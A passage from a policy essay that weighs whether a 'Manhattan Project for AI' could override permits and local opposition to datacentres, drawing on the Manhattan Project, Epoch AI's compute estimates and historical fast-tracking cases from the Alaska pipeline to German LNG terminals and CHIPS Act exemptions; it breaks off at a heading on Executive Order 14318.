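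Payment was slow too. Thirteen months after the Hanford order, General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the project, complained in *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington* (1944) that only 110 of about 1,200 condemned tracts had been paid for in full. He wanted more judges to clear the backlog and juries kept off the site because of the secrecy.

None of this delayed construction, because the owners could contest only how much they were paid. This is a precedent for overriding property rights, but a datacentre developer usually has a willing seller. The opponents in Stokes County and Effingham County are mostly neighbours, and a forced purchase of the site wouldn't stop them unless federal ownership also removed the county's vote.

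The project got its supplies through a national rationing system, in which the War Production Board gave each military programme a priority rating and manufacturers had to fill orders according to those ratings. A companion volume by the Manhattan District (1947) shows that the project's general rating began at AA-3 in July 1942, level with other war construction, because a higher one would have attracted attention. In September, however, the project was allowed to put the top rating, AAA, on individual orders that would otherwise be late. Its general rating reached AA-1 only in July 1944. According to the volume, the project could not have succeeded without priority, though that claim is to be expected in a history of the priorities office.

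This is the part of the wartime programme that a president could repeat most easily, through Title I of the Defense Production Act. But a priority rating only determines who gets a scarce turbine first, and does not add to the supply. The Manhattan District had the same problem with copper, and used silver instead where it could.

Electricity was easier, because the government had been building dams since the 1930s and the Army did not have to persuade any private utility or state regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, supplied Oak Ridge. The Army chose Hanford partly for the hydroelectric power from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It asked another federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, to supply a "mystery load" there, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

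Oak Ridge also used much less electricity than the seventh of the American total that is often claimed. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from the records that the site used about 0.9% in August 1945, its busiest month, or 269 megawatts on average. The computers alone at Amazon's New Carlisle campus can draw nearly four times as much. Reed suspects that the claim confused national generation with the Tennessee Valley Authority's, of which Oak Ridge's full capacity was about an eighth. The Authority grew from 1,493 to 2,507 megawatts between November 1942 and August 1945, so the government was adding power as well as reserving it.

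### What Congress knew

Most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing it. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that Congress approved $800 million in 1944 through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood. When Senator Harry Truman began asking about the unexplained spending, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

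The project was less secret than this suggests. According to Patterson (1945), a War Department memo, the money came from funds for the Army engineers and for "expediting production". Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, and General George Marshall had told a House subcommittee in closed sessions, in general terms, why the requests for these funds were so large. Patterson adds that members had also heard a good deal from their constituents, which is unsurprising given that more than 100,000 people worked on the project.

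Secrecy did more to limit the questions Congress could ask than to hide the building sites. The subcommittee that investigated Oak Ridge could examine whether farmers had received a fair price for their land, but it could not judge whether the Army needed the land.

### The rules that came later

Congress passed NEPA a generation after the Manhattan Project, so Groves did not have to waive it. The modern Clean Air Act dates from 1970, the Clean Water Act from 1972 and the Endangered Species Act from 1973. Even the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law people use to challenge federal agencies in court, dates only from 1946. No nuclear regulator existed to license the reactors at Hanford. Many American cities had zoning, but it would have given farmers little protection against the Army.

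The government overrode property rights and ordinary congressional scrutiny, and put its orders ahead of manufacturers' other customers. It had statutory authority for at least the property and supply measures. There were almost no rules on pollution or public consultation for it to override. A president who wanted to build at the same speed today would have to remove laws that the wartime project never faced, and the project's success is no evidence that a president could do that.

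Hanford is much of the reason to be wary of trying. The site still has about 55 million gallons of hazardous and radioactive waste in 177 tanks. *Hanford Cleanup*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives an official estimate of $364 billion to $589 billion to finish the clean-up, with active work until 2086. The government had spent $65 billion by April 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. Building Hanford and running it through 1945 cost about $6 billion in 2012 dollars.

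Wartime haste explains only part of the cleanup bill, since Hanford went on producing plutonium until the late 1980s. A datacentre also leaves nothing comparable behind. Its turbines pollute the air while they run, and its owners can switch them off. But Hanford shows that when no rule requires anyone to study a cost, planners can leave it out of a project's accounts, and people who had no say can later face a bill many times larger.

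### The German bomb

Jones (1985) writes in *Manhattan*, the US Army's official history of the project, that the scientists who gathered at Los Alamos in early 1943 believed they were in a desperate race with Germany. The belief was reasonable, because scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the Allies had very little reliable intelligence about what had happened since.

The race with Germany was already over by mid-1942. Atomic Archive notes that the German programme had foundered by then and never got past the laboratory stage. The Army hadn't yet taken any land at Oak Ridge, and almost all of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was still unspent.

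The Allies found this out through Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed their troops into Europe to look for German scientists and equipment. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), fears of a German bomb lasted until the mission's discoveries in 1944. By then construction had peaked at both main sites, and the plants were close to producing fissile material for bombs.

The work continued with a different justification. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help to win the war sooner and save American lives. He added that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. The first reason was serious because the United States was still fighting Japan, but the second would have applied whether or not any enemy had a programme.

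This history supports the forecast that fear of a rival can mobilise a government, even when the fear is mistaken. It also gives some support to critics who worry about starting a race that the other side isn't running, because reassuring news about Germany arrived late and changed nothing. An important difference is that American officials in 1943 had no way to inspect a German reactor, whereas anyone can now test the many AI models that Chinese companies release openly. A secret Chinese project would still be hard to rule out, but officials today have much less excuse for misjudging the ordinary state of the competition.

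### The analogy in Washington

The comparison entered official policy in November 2024. The first recommendation that year from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. Epoch AI noted in July 2025 that the Energy Department, which inherited the wartime laboratories, had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and offered to use its powers to help such an effort succeed.

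Some proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI are much more modest than the name suggests. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Major General Jake Kwon and the center's Benjamin Jensen argue that the Army's main contribution to the bomb was to build and guard the places where scientists could work. They want it to do something similar for AI. Reservists would help build datacentres and power plants for short periods, and teams of soldiers would help companies resist spies and hackers. Kwon and Jensen accept that the companies would still do most of the building. Some of the places where the Energy Department wants new AI datacentres, including Oak Ridge, are old Manhattan Project sites.

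In November 2025 President Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission, the scientific AI platform whose legal basis CAFE questioned. The order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 90 days to identify computing power that it or its industry partners already had. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity of American science.

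The order falls far short of what Groves did. It provides no new money, takes no land, gives the platform no priority over other customers for chips, and doesn't address permits. Its models are meant for scientific research, whereas the Commission wanted a race to AGI. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission to the Apollo programme, which suggests that they wanted a famous example of national effort and weren't too particular about which one. A government can use the wartime comparison without using wartime powers, so the comparison alone is poor evidence that an override is coming.

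### How large a national project could get

Epoch AI estimated what an AI Manhattan Project could achieve by the end of 2027. It assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computing power, and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. It didn't predict that any of this would happen.

The calculation starts with money. At its peak NASA received about 0.8% of GDP, equal to $244 billion a year at the time of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes three years of that, with 80% going on hardware. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a dollar spent in the second year counts as 1.3 and one spent in the third as 1.69. The total is worth about $780 billion of hardware at first-year prices:

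$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) ≈ $780 billion

Each dollar buys about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second. Lower-precision arithmetic doubles that, but chips run at only about 40% of their maximum speed during training. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the project could therefore carry out about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

Epoch AI also made another estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies and assuming one project got most of those chips. The project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI's headline estimate is 2 × 10^29, roughly 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

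The first route uses a high estimate of historical spending. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Epoch AI's figure for Apollo is higher, apparently because it includes all of NASA's spending. Using 0.4% halves the result to about 6 × 10^28. Epoch AI also assumes three consecutive years of peak spending, but the original projects were not funded that way. Even so, a training run a hundred times larger than any before it would still be extraordinary.

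The second route implies that private companies were already on course to match the Apollo budget without a national project, if Nvidia's sales were heading for about $230 billion a year. The government would mainly contribute by combining these companies' computing resources, which Epoch AI thinks would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. But the government would have to persuade rival companies to hand over their most valuable equipment, or seize it. Seizure would be legally difficult, because the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

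Electricity is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI calculates that a single site with all those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts. It notes that American developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of this to one place and give the project priority for equipment. But the 7.4 gigawatt figure is based on 40% utilisation, and a chip running at 40% of its theoretical computing rate may still draw most of its rated power, so actual demand could be much higher. Epoch AI also suggests requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, although the Act's requisition power lapsed long ago.

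More than half of the period Epoch AI allowed for the project has passed, and nobody has started it. Even Microsoft's Wisconsin site should have less than a third of the necessary power in 2028, a year after the project was supposed to finish. A government that began now could still pool the chips that companies have installed across the country. Training over many sites would avoid the need for one enormous power supply, but the government would have to be good enough at splitting up the training run. Epoch AI also warned that developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before they trust a much larger run, which causes a delay that money can't easily remove.

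### Where the two cases differ

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owned the bomb and paid contractors to build it | Private companies own the leading models and most of the chips |
| Secrecy | Most of Congress did not know the purpose | Companies advertise their models, and satellites can see the datacentres |
| End point | A bomb that worked | No agreed finish; each model leads to another |
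| War | Congress had declared it | The United States and China are not at war |
| Civilian use | None during the war | Businesses and the public already use the technology |

The declared war matters most legally. Congress had passed the statutes that Groves relied on because of the war, which also made judges and landowners less willing to resist.

Ownership affects who can object to an override and who gains from it. CAFE points out that the wartime government owned the weapon it paid for, whereas the Genesis Mission defers the terms on which its private partners can sell the results. Farmers near Oak Ridge lost their land to the Army, but if a county loses its power over a datacentre today, the main beneficiary may be a company with shareholders. Voters are likely to tolerate that less.

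A temporary exemption for AI training is harder to design because AI development has no defined end point. The Manhattan Project's goal was to build an atomic bomb, and the Trinity test in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. A waiver "until AGI" might never expire, because there is little agreement about what AGI is. Commercial use adds to the problem, because a site may train a frontier model and later serve customers under the same emergency exemption.

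Some differences make AI easier than the bomb. The bomb's designers didn't know which method of making the explosive would work, and a 1942 report to President Roosevelt listed four, so the government built several kinds of plant at once. Kwon and Jensen observe that AI developers already share the basic mathematics and compete mainly on data, chips and refinement. Several companies are also testing different approaches at their own expense. That is a fair argument against merging the companies, since a single national project could gain computing power but lose that variety.

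### The Apollo alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell say they think the Commission chose the wrong precedent. Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They would model a national programme on Apollo, which was public, run by civilians and useful to industry as well as the armed forces.

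Their main reason is that AI is useful in thousands of jobs, unlike a single weapon, so they expect the advantage to go to whichever country uses it best across the whole economy. A secret laboratory would be bad at spreading it. They also worry that a secret military project could turn Americans against AI. In their view, Americans turned against nuclear power because they associated it with bombs and invisible radiation. That explanation is probably too simple, since reactors also became very expensive to build, but it is hard to see how secrecy would make people more comfortable with AI.

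Chessen and Martell's programme would pay for AI education and for local advisers who help small businesses adopt the technology, modelled on the government's agricultural extension offices. It would fund safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, better scientific data, and a large expansion of electricity generation, especially nuclear. It would also include diplomacy with China. They fear that a Manhattan-style programme would provoke a contest in building datacentres and power plants, which China is good at.

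Apollo is an odd model for avoiding a race, because President Kennedy launched it to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. But that race was safer, because the loser could accept defeat without fearing for its survival and neither side had much reason to attack the other's rockets. An AI race could be similar only if Chessen and Martell are right that no one will get a decisive weapon from AI. If Aschenbrenner is right instead, calling the programme Apollo won't reassure Beijing.

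An open programme would probably have a stronger case for public support. As CAFE notes, Congress authorised Apollo through a series of NASA laws, and similar legislation would give an AI programme a firmer legal basis than an executive order. But the programme would still need to build power plants. Most of Apollo's construction was finished before NEPA took effect in 1970, so Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, doesn't show how to get a 5-gigawatt site through a modern environmental review.

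## Other cases in which security urgency met regulation

Unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline was subject to NEPA. Its builders were nearly ready to start but had not begun construction when the law took effect on 1 January 1970.

### The Trans-Alaska Pipeline

In 1968 oil companies found a field of nearly 10 billion barrels at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. They planned to send the oil 800 miles south to the port of Valdez through a buried pipe. According to PBS's *Alaska Pipeline Chronology*, $100 million worth of steel pipe had reached Valdez by September 1969. But the hot oil would melt the frozen ground supporting the pipe. Jim Moorman, a lawyer for three environmental groups, asked the Interior Department for the study that NEPA now required and got eight pages, as he recalled in Eye on the Arctic's *What environmentalists won by losing the Trans-Alaska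 Pipeline battle* (2017). The groups sued in March 1970, and a federal judge halted the project the next month.

The companies spent three more years on engineering and paperwork. They gave up on burying the whole line and designed sections that were raised, insulated, or set on sliders to flex in an earthquake. The government's final environmental study ran to nine volumes. In August 1972 the judge decided that this was enough and lifted his injunction, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him in *Wilderness Society v. Morton*. The immediate obstacle was now a 1920 law that limited a pipeline's path across federal land to 50 feet, half the width the companies wanted.

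Only Congress could change that limit, and the pipeline's supporters used the same bill to get rid of the NEPA case. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska proposed an amendment declaring that the Interior Department had met all of NEPA's requirements. The Senate passed it on 17 July 1973, after Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Senator Henry Jackson, NEPA's main author, had introduced the bill to widen the path but opposed the amendment. The League of Conservation Voters' *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way II* (1973) quotes his warning that it "would set a dangerous precedent". According to Resources' *Environmental Trade-Offs and Other Choices*, both houses also voted by large margins against studying a route through Canada.

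Gravel won the Senate vote by a single vote in July, three months before the start of the Arab oil embargo, which people often credit with forcing this law through. Fuel was already short that summer, which probably helped him. The embargo then removed most of the remaining opposition, and the final bill passed by a wide margin. According to Eye on the Arctic, the bill might not have reached the president without the embargo.

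The Act ordered federal officials to issue the permits with no further NEPA review. Officials could skip procedures, but they still had to include the permit conditions that other laws required. Opponents could still challenge the provision itself, or claim that an official had violated the Constitution or gone beyond the Act, but they had only 60 days to sue. Congress also made the pipeline's owners pay up to $350 million per incident for damage, even without proof of fault.

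The Interior Department granted the right of way on 3 January 1974, seven weeks after President Nixon signed the Act. Nobody knows how long the lawsuit would otherwise have lasted, though supporters feared it would take years. The first oil flowed in June 1977, more than three years after the embargo ended. By then the pipeline had cost over $8 billion, nearly nine times the original estimate. PBS attributes much of this to making the pipeline safer for the environment than the companies had first planned.

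Congress acted after the lawsuit had produced a better design. The same law in 1970 would have authorised a hot pipe buried in permafrost. Eye on the Arctic acknowledges that the companies might have corrected the design anyway, but the lawsuit forced them to prove that they had. In 2002 an earthquake of magnitude 7.9 damaged some of the pipeline's supports, but the pipe held. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez, carrying oil from the pipeline's terminal, spilled more than 11 million gallons into Prince William Sound. A route through Canada would not have needed tankers from Valdez. The final law ordered a study of pipelines through Canada, but it gave the Interior Department two years to report and let the Alaskan permits go ahead in the meantime.

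Alaska also offers an example of a project that stalled even after Congress eased its approval. *Transporting North Slope Gas to Market* (1977), an Environmental Law Reporter article on a proposed gas pipeline, accepts that the litigation had delayed the oil line. Congress tried to prevent similar delays with a 1976 law that created a special approval process for the gas line and limited court review. President Carter chose a route the following year, but the companies could not finance the Alaskan section, which remained unbuilt for decades.

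### Border barriers

Unlike the pipeline Act, which covered one project, a waiver that Congress passed in 2005 for barriers on the American border has covered many. Presidents have kept using it long after the original dispute.

That dispute concerned the last part of a 14-mile fence near San Diego. The federal government wanted to fill in a canyon called Smuggler's Gulch, close to a protected estuary, and the California Coastal Commission objected. A 1996 law already let the government waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act for border barriers, but it did not cover the coastal law that let the commission object. Congress dealt with this in the REAL ID Act, which it attached to an emergency spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Immigration* describes the act's broader power to waive laws that might impede the rapid construction of barriers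 and roads along the border. The Secretary of Homeland Security can waive any legal requirement that he or she considers an obstacle. Courts can hear only constitutional objections, which opponents again have 60 days to bring.

Secretary Michael Chertoff waived the laws for the San Diego section in September 2005. Workers didn't finish it until 2009, which suggests that the commission was only one of several causes of delay. In 2008 Chertoff waived more than thirty laws for hundreds of miles of barrier elsewhere. Environmental groups argued that Congress couldn't give one official so much power, but they lost in the lower courts and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals. The Trump administration used the waiver power repeatedly, and the Biden administration used it in Texas in 2023.

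Even this waiver left the slow process of compulsory purchase in place. Much of the border in Texas is private land, and the government had to bring hundreds of cases there. Some disputes over payment lasted more than a decade, though the government could usually take possession before they were settled, as at Hanford.

This waiver is the closest American precedent for what a datacentre override would need, because it covers state and local rules as well as federal ones. It has an easier legal basis, though, because guarding the border is a federal job and the federal government owns the barriers, whereas an AI datacentre would normally belong to a company. The waiver also shows how an exemption can extend beyond its first use. Legislators who voted for it because of a few miles of border near San Diego created a power that applies along the whole border and has no expiry date.

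### Germany's gas terminals

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and more than half of its imported gas came from Russia. The government wanted floating terminals, ships that turn LNG back into gas and feed it into pipelines on shore. An environmental impact assessment and the usual periods for public objections could have delayed the terminals past the coming winter.

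A government email released as *Formulierungshilfe für den Gesetzentwurf zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2023) outlines a plan to take a German bill on liquefied natural gas through both houses of parliament in about a week, with one day for the committee stage. Parliament roughly kept to this schedule. The first reading was on 12 May 2022, according to Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour* (2022). The Bundestag passed the bill on 19 May, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it the next day. The law took effect on 1 June.

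The law names six possible terminal sites. Officials there must waive the environmental assessment for a floating terminal if quick approval would probably make a relevant contribution to averting a gas crisis. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, they can assume this for any terminal with a capacity of at least 5 billion cubic metres a year. The waiver also covers pipelines, but terminals built on land still need an assessment. Parliament also shortened the time for public objections and allowed fossil LNG imports at these sites only until the end of 2043.

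The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, could supply 7.5 billion cubic metres of gas a year, or about 8.5% of Germany's needs, according to Global Construction Review's *Free from Russia's grip*. Uniper, the energy company developing it, praised the local authority for working at eight times its normal speed. Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* reports that builders finished the pier and pipelines in 194 days, and attributes the pace to exceptional permits and the lack of an environmental assessment. Counting back from the inauguration on 15 November gives a start date of 5 May, a week before the Bundestag first debated the law, so some of the speed came from officials' willingness to let work begin early.

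It is hard to say how much time the law itself saved. According to *Implementing CHIPS*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Germany normally approves even its largest infrastructure projects within two years. A developer who needed most of that time would have missed at least one winter and possibly two. The terminal was supplying gas by the end of December, and Germany got through the winter without rationing, though mild weather, lower demand and gas from neighbouring countries helped too.

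Environmental groups objected to the chlorine that the Wilhelmshaven ship used to keep its seawater pipes clean and then discharged into the bay. Others doubted that the country still faced a gas shortage after the first winter. In a later case over a section of a terminal's connecting pipeline, the Federal Administrative Court accepted that the shortage continued and refused an urgent application to stop the work, according to Aussiedlerbote's *No environmental impact assessment for LNG terminal*. The waiver depended on officials saying there was a crisis and judges accepting that claim.

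### Subsidised chip plants

The American exemption for chip plants is the closest case to AI in both subject and motive. Semiconductor companies had long built factories under state and local permits, with little involvement from NEPA. The CHIPS Act of 2022 accidentally changed this because its federal subsidies could turn a private factory into a federal action subject to NEPA review. CSIS reported that the industry feared reviews would delay plants by more than two years. Full environmental impact statements had taken an average of 4.5 years between 2013 and 2018. Using a common estimate of delay costs, CSIS calculated that each year of delay might add about $1 billion to the cost of Intel's planned $20 billion investment in Ohio.

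Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed an exemption. It passed the Senate unanimously in December 2023 and the House by 257 votes to 125 in September 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Federally funded US chip fabs to be exempt from NEPA environmental reviews*.

The House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), resembles the present argument over datacentres. Representative Jen Kiggans said, "We cannot afford to lose this race with China." Representative Summer Lee replied that "the rush is fake" and recalled the polluted sites that earlier chip factories had left in Silicon Valley. Representative Frank Pallone quoted the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had at first worried about the reviews but later told Congress that her department was on track to complete them before it made any awards.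 If she was right, officials had already dealt with the problem that the exemption was meant to solve.

Under Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a subsidy doesn't trigger NEPA if the project started by the end of 2024, if the aid is a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants cover no more than 10% of the cost. Expansions that don't more than double a site can also skip the detailed study. *Building Chips in America Act* (2024), from Senator Kelly's office, stresses that clean air and water laws still apply, as do state permit requirements. But in Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024), a Sierra Club official warned that communities would now depend on promises in chip makers' contracts with the government, and that the contracts don't always include them.

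Micron's $100 billion complex in Clay, New York, shows that the exemption can do little for a difficult site. The company's grants come to less than 4% of its planned investment, well under the 10% limit. But the Act left all the other reasons for a NEPA review in place, and the project needed one because Micron wanted to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* records that the Commerce Department finished the full review on 16 December 2025, more than a year after the exemption became law.

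Micron broke ground a month later. On the same day, the advocacy organisation Jobs to Move America (2026) announced that it and a group of residents had sued in a New York state court over the factory's possible effects on health and the environment. They claim that the environmental review was rushed (WRVO, *As officials celebrate Micron's groundbreaking*, 2026), and they also want guaranteed economic benefits for the area. A federal exemption could not have kept this dispute out of state court, because it concerns state law.

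Other chip plants had problems that no environmental waiver would solve. The Congressional Research Service found that Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, had each delayed plans while waiting for federal money. TSMC also ran short of workers who could install its equipment in Arizona. Intel moved the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030 because of weak demand, and TSMC later brought its second Arizona plant forward by a year because customers wanted more AI chips. Micron's first plant slipped from 2028 to 2030. The county government attributed that delay to shortages of labour and supplies, although federal comments on the company's environmental plans had reportedly caused an earlier one. The Congressional Research Service says only that the exemption may speed up construction.

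### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme announced in May 2020 to produce Covid vaccines, sped up nearly everything except the final test of whether they worked. A vaccine usually takes many years because each stage starts only after the one before it ends, and no company wants to build a factory for a product that may fail its trials. The programme paid companies to start manufacturing while the trials were still running, and the government would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed. It also signed contracts to buy hundreds of millions of doses in advance and used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies.

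The trials also overlapped, but they were still large, with about 44,000 people in Pfizer's and 30,000 in Moderna's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Pfizer had declined federal money for development but had an advance order. The programme fell far short of its target of 300 million doses by January 2021 because production proved harder to speed up than research.

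The law did allow two exceptions. A federal declaration shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over injuries, and the FDA used an emergency authorisation, which by statute requires only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective, much less than a normal licence requires. But the FDA asked for more than the statute required. In June it told companies that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and in October it added that half the participants should have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. The October rule made an authorisation before the November election almost impossible, and the FDA published it despite resistance from the White House.

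The vaccine makers helped to preserve the FDA's standard. In September the heads of nine companies publicly promised not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They needed customers to trust the result, and an FDA decision that looked political would have been less useful to them. A datacentre developer gets no such benefit from an environmental study, since its customers will buy computing power whether or not the neighbours were consulted. The vaccine programme is therefore a good precedent for spending public money to run slow steps in parallel, but most builders lack the vaccine makers' reason to defend the standard they must meet.

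### When rivalry was not enough

President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner, the day after Pan American said it would order the British and French Concorde. The Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. The federal government agreed to pay most of the development costs, and Boeing won the contract with a design for a larger and faster aircraft than either rival.

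The main obstacle to the American supersonic airliner was noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by producing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could never learn to live with them. Opponents also objected to the cost and raised fears about effects on the upper atmosphere. By early 1971 both Concorde and the Tu-144 had flown, and President Nixon argued that the country must not give up its lead in aviation. That March the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end funding, after the House had done the same.

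The American supersonic airliner ended because Congress stopped funding it, not because a court or environmental agency blocked it. The program needed new money from Congress every year, and each vote gave opponents another chance to stop it. Losing this race turned out to do the United States very little harm, since only fourteen Concordes entered airline service and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

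The MX missile had a stronger security case. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the country's land-based missiles in their silos. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that an attacker would not know which shelters to hit. The Air Force had to study the environmental effects under NEPA. It also needed Congress to pass a law, because the Engle Act of 1958 requires one before the armed forces can take more than 5,000 acres of public land, except in wartime or a declared national emergency.

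Ranchers worried about water and grazing land, Western Shoshone people claimed some of the same land, and many residents did not want to become a target for thousands of Soviet warheads. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church, to which most people in Utah belonged, publicly opposed the plan. President Reagan dropped it that October. He supported the missile and had promised to strengthen American forces, but several of his allies in the two states opposed the shelters. Local resistance was not the only reason, since his administration also argued that the Soviet Union could add warheads as quickly as the United States could add shelters.

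The Air Force eventually put fifty of the missiles into existing silos in Wyoming, where the government already had the land. Residents of Utah and Nevada had defeated the proposed site and basing method but could not stop the weapon itself. Similarly, a county that refuses a datacentre may only cause it to be built in another county.

Project Chariot was a much weaker proposal. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, planned to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast with a series of nuclear explosions. The physicist Edward Teller promoted it as proof that nuclear explosives could be useful in peacetime. The people of Point Hope, an Inupiat village about 30 miles away, hunted at the site, and no nearby industry needed a harbour.

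The village council voted unanimously against the plan in 1959. The commission had meanwhile hired biologists to study the area, partly to answer its critics, and some found reasons for concern. Lichen absorbs fallout directly from the air, caribou eat the lichen, and people in Point Hope ate the caribou. Two of the biologists lost their university posts after they spoke out. By 1962 the commission had shelved the project, saying it could get the information it wanted from tests in Nevada. Point Hope prevailed eight years before NEPA and without a statutory veto, but hardly anyone needed the project it opposed.

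### Comparing the cases

| Case | Felt emergency | Act of the legislature | Narrow, physical object | Local consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Alaska Pipeline, 1973 | Partly at the key vote; yes by final passage | Yes | Yes, one pipeline | Mixed; state in favour, several Native villages opposed | Congress ended the NEPA case; oil flowed in 1977 |
| Border barriers, 2005 | Yes, after the 2001 attacks | Yes | At first; later the whole border | No, in California | Officials waived the laws and kept the power |
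| German LNG terminals, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, six named places | Mixed; state authorities in favour | No environmental assessment; first terminal built in 194 days |
| Subsidised chip plants, 2024 | Partly; rivalry with China | Yes | Yes, plants receiving aid | Mostly; state and local permits remained | Many plants exempt; Micron still reviewed |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Yes | For money; existing law for the rest | Yes, a few vaccines | Not applicable | Faster production; large trials still required |
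| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | No; commercial rivalry | No, Congress refused money | Yes, one aircraft | No; widespread objections to noise | Cancelled |
| MX shelters, 1981 | Partly | No statute secured the land | No, 4,600 shelters in two states | No | Shelters dropped; missiles went to Wyoming |
| Project Chariot, 1962 | No | No | Yes, one harbour | No | Shelved |

In every case where the legal obstacles fell, a legislature had voted to remove them. This is consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman, who had seized the steel mills without such a vote. The pattern is partly true by definition, because a statute is the usual way to set another statute aside. A sense of emergency helped most when people knew when the danger would arrive. Germans knew when winter would start, but nobody could name a date by which the United States needed a supersonic airliner.

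The chip exemption is the best evidence that rivalry can change a law without an emergency. But Congress only removed a review that its own subsidies had introduced two years earlier, and it left state and county powers unchanged. The exemption was a much smaller concession than taking away a county board's vote would be.

Local consent matters less in these cases than one might hope. Congress wrote the broader waiver because California objected to the San Diego fence. In Utah and Nevada, local opponents had senators close to the president, and the Air Force could replace the site. Narrow scope doesn't separate the successes from the failures either, since the airliner and the Alaskan harbour were both specific projects that failed. But it may still affect what kind of bill can pass. A law for six named datacentres would resemble the German one, while a law for every large datacentre would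 affect many more districts and give many more legislators a reason to vote no.

Eight cases can't settle much. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, so at least half of the combinations have no example here. Several entries in the table are also debatable. For example, the pipeline's emergency entry depends on whether it is coded by the date of the Senate's vote or the date of Nixon's signature. The cases aren't independent either, because drafters copy what has worked. The border waiver, for example, has the same 60-day limit on lawsuits as the pipeline Act. Seven of the eight cases are American.

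The way these cases were chosen is a bigger problem. They are famous because a project overcame strong resistance or suffered a dramatic defeat. They leave out projects that got routine exemptions in appropriations bills, which makes overrides look rarer than they are. They also leave out projects that the military dropped as soon as a governor objected, which makes overrides look more common than they are. A better test would start with every bill since 1970 that proposed to exempt a project from environmental review on security grounds, then count how many passed and how many of the exempted projects finished sooner as a result.

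## Federal fast-tracking and its opponents in the United States, 2025 to 2026

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directs federal agencies to speed up permits for large AI datacentres and for the chips and power equipment they depend on. According to the order, this will extend the United States' lead in technologies essential to national security. Because Congress had not passed a new statute for datacentres, as it had for the Alaskan pipeline and the border fence, the order could only direct agencies to use powers they already had.

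### What the executive order changed

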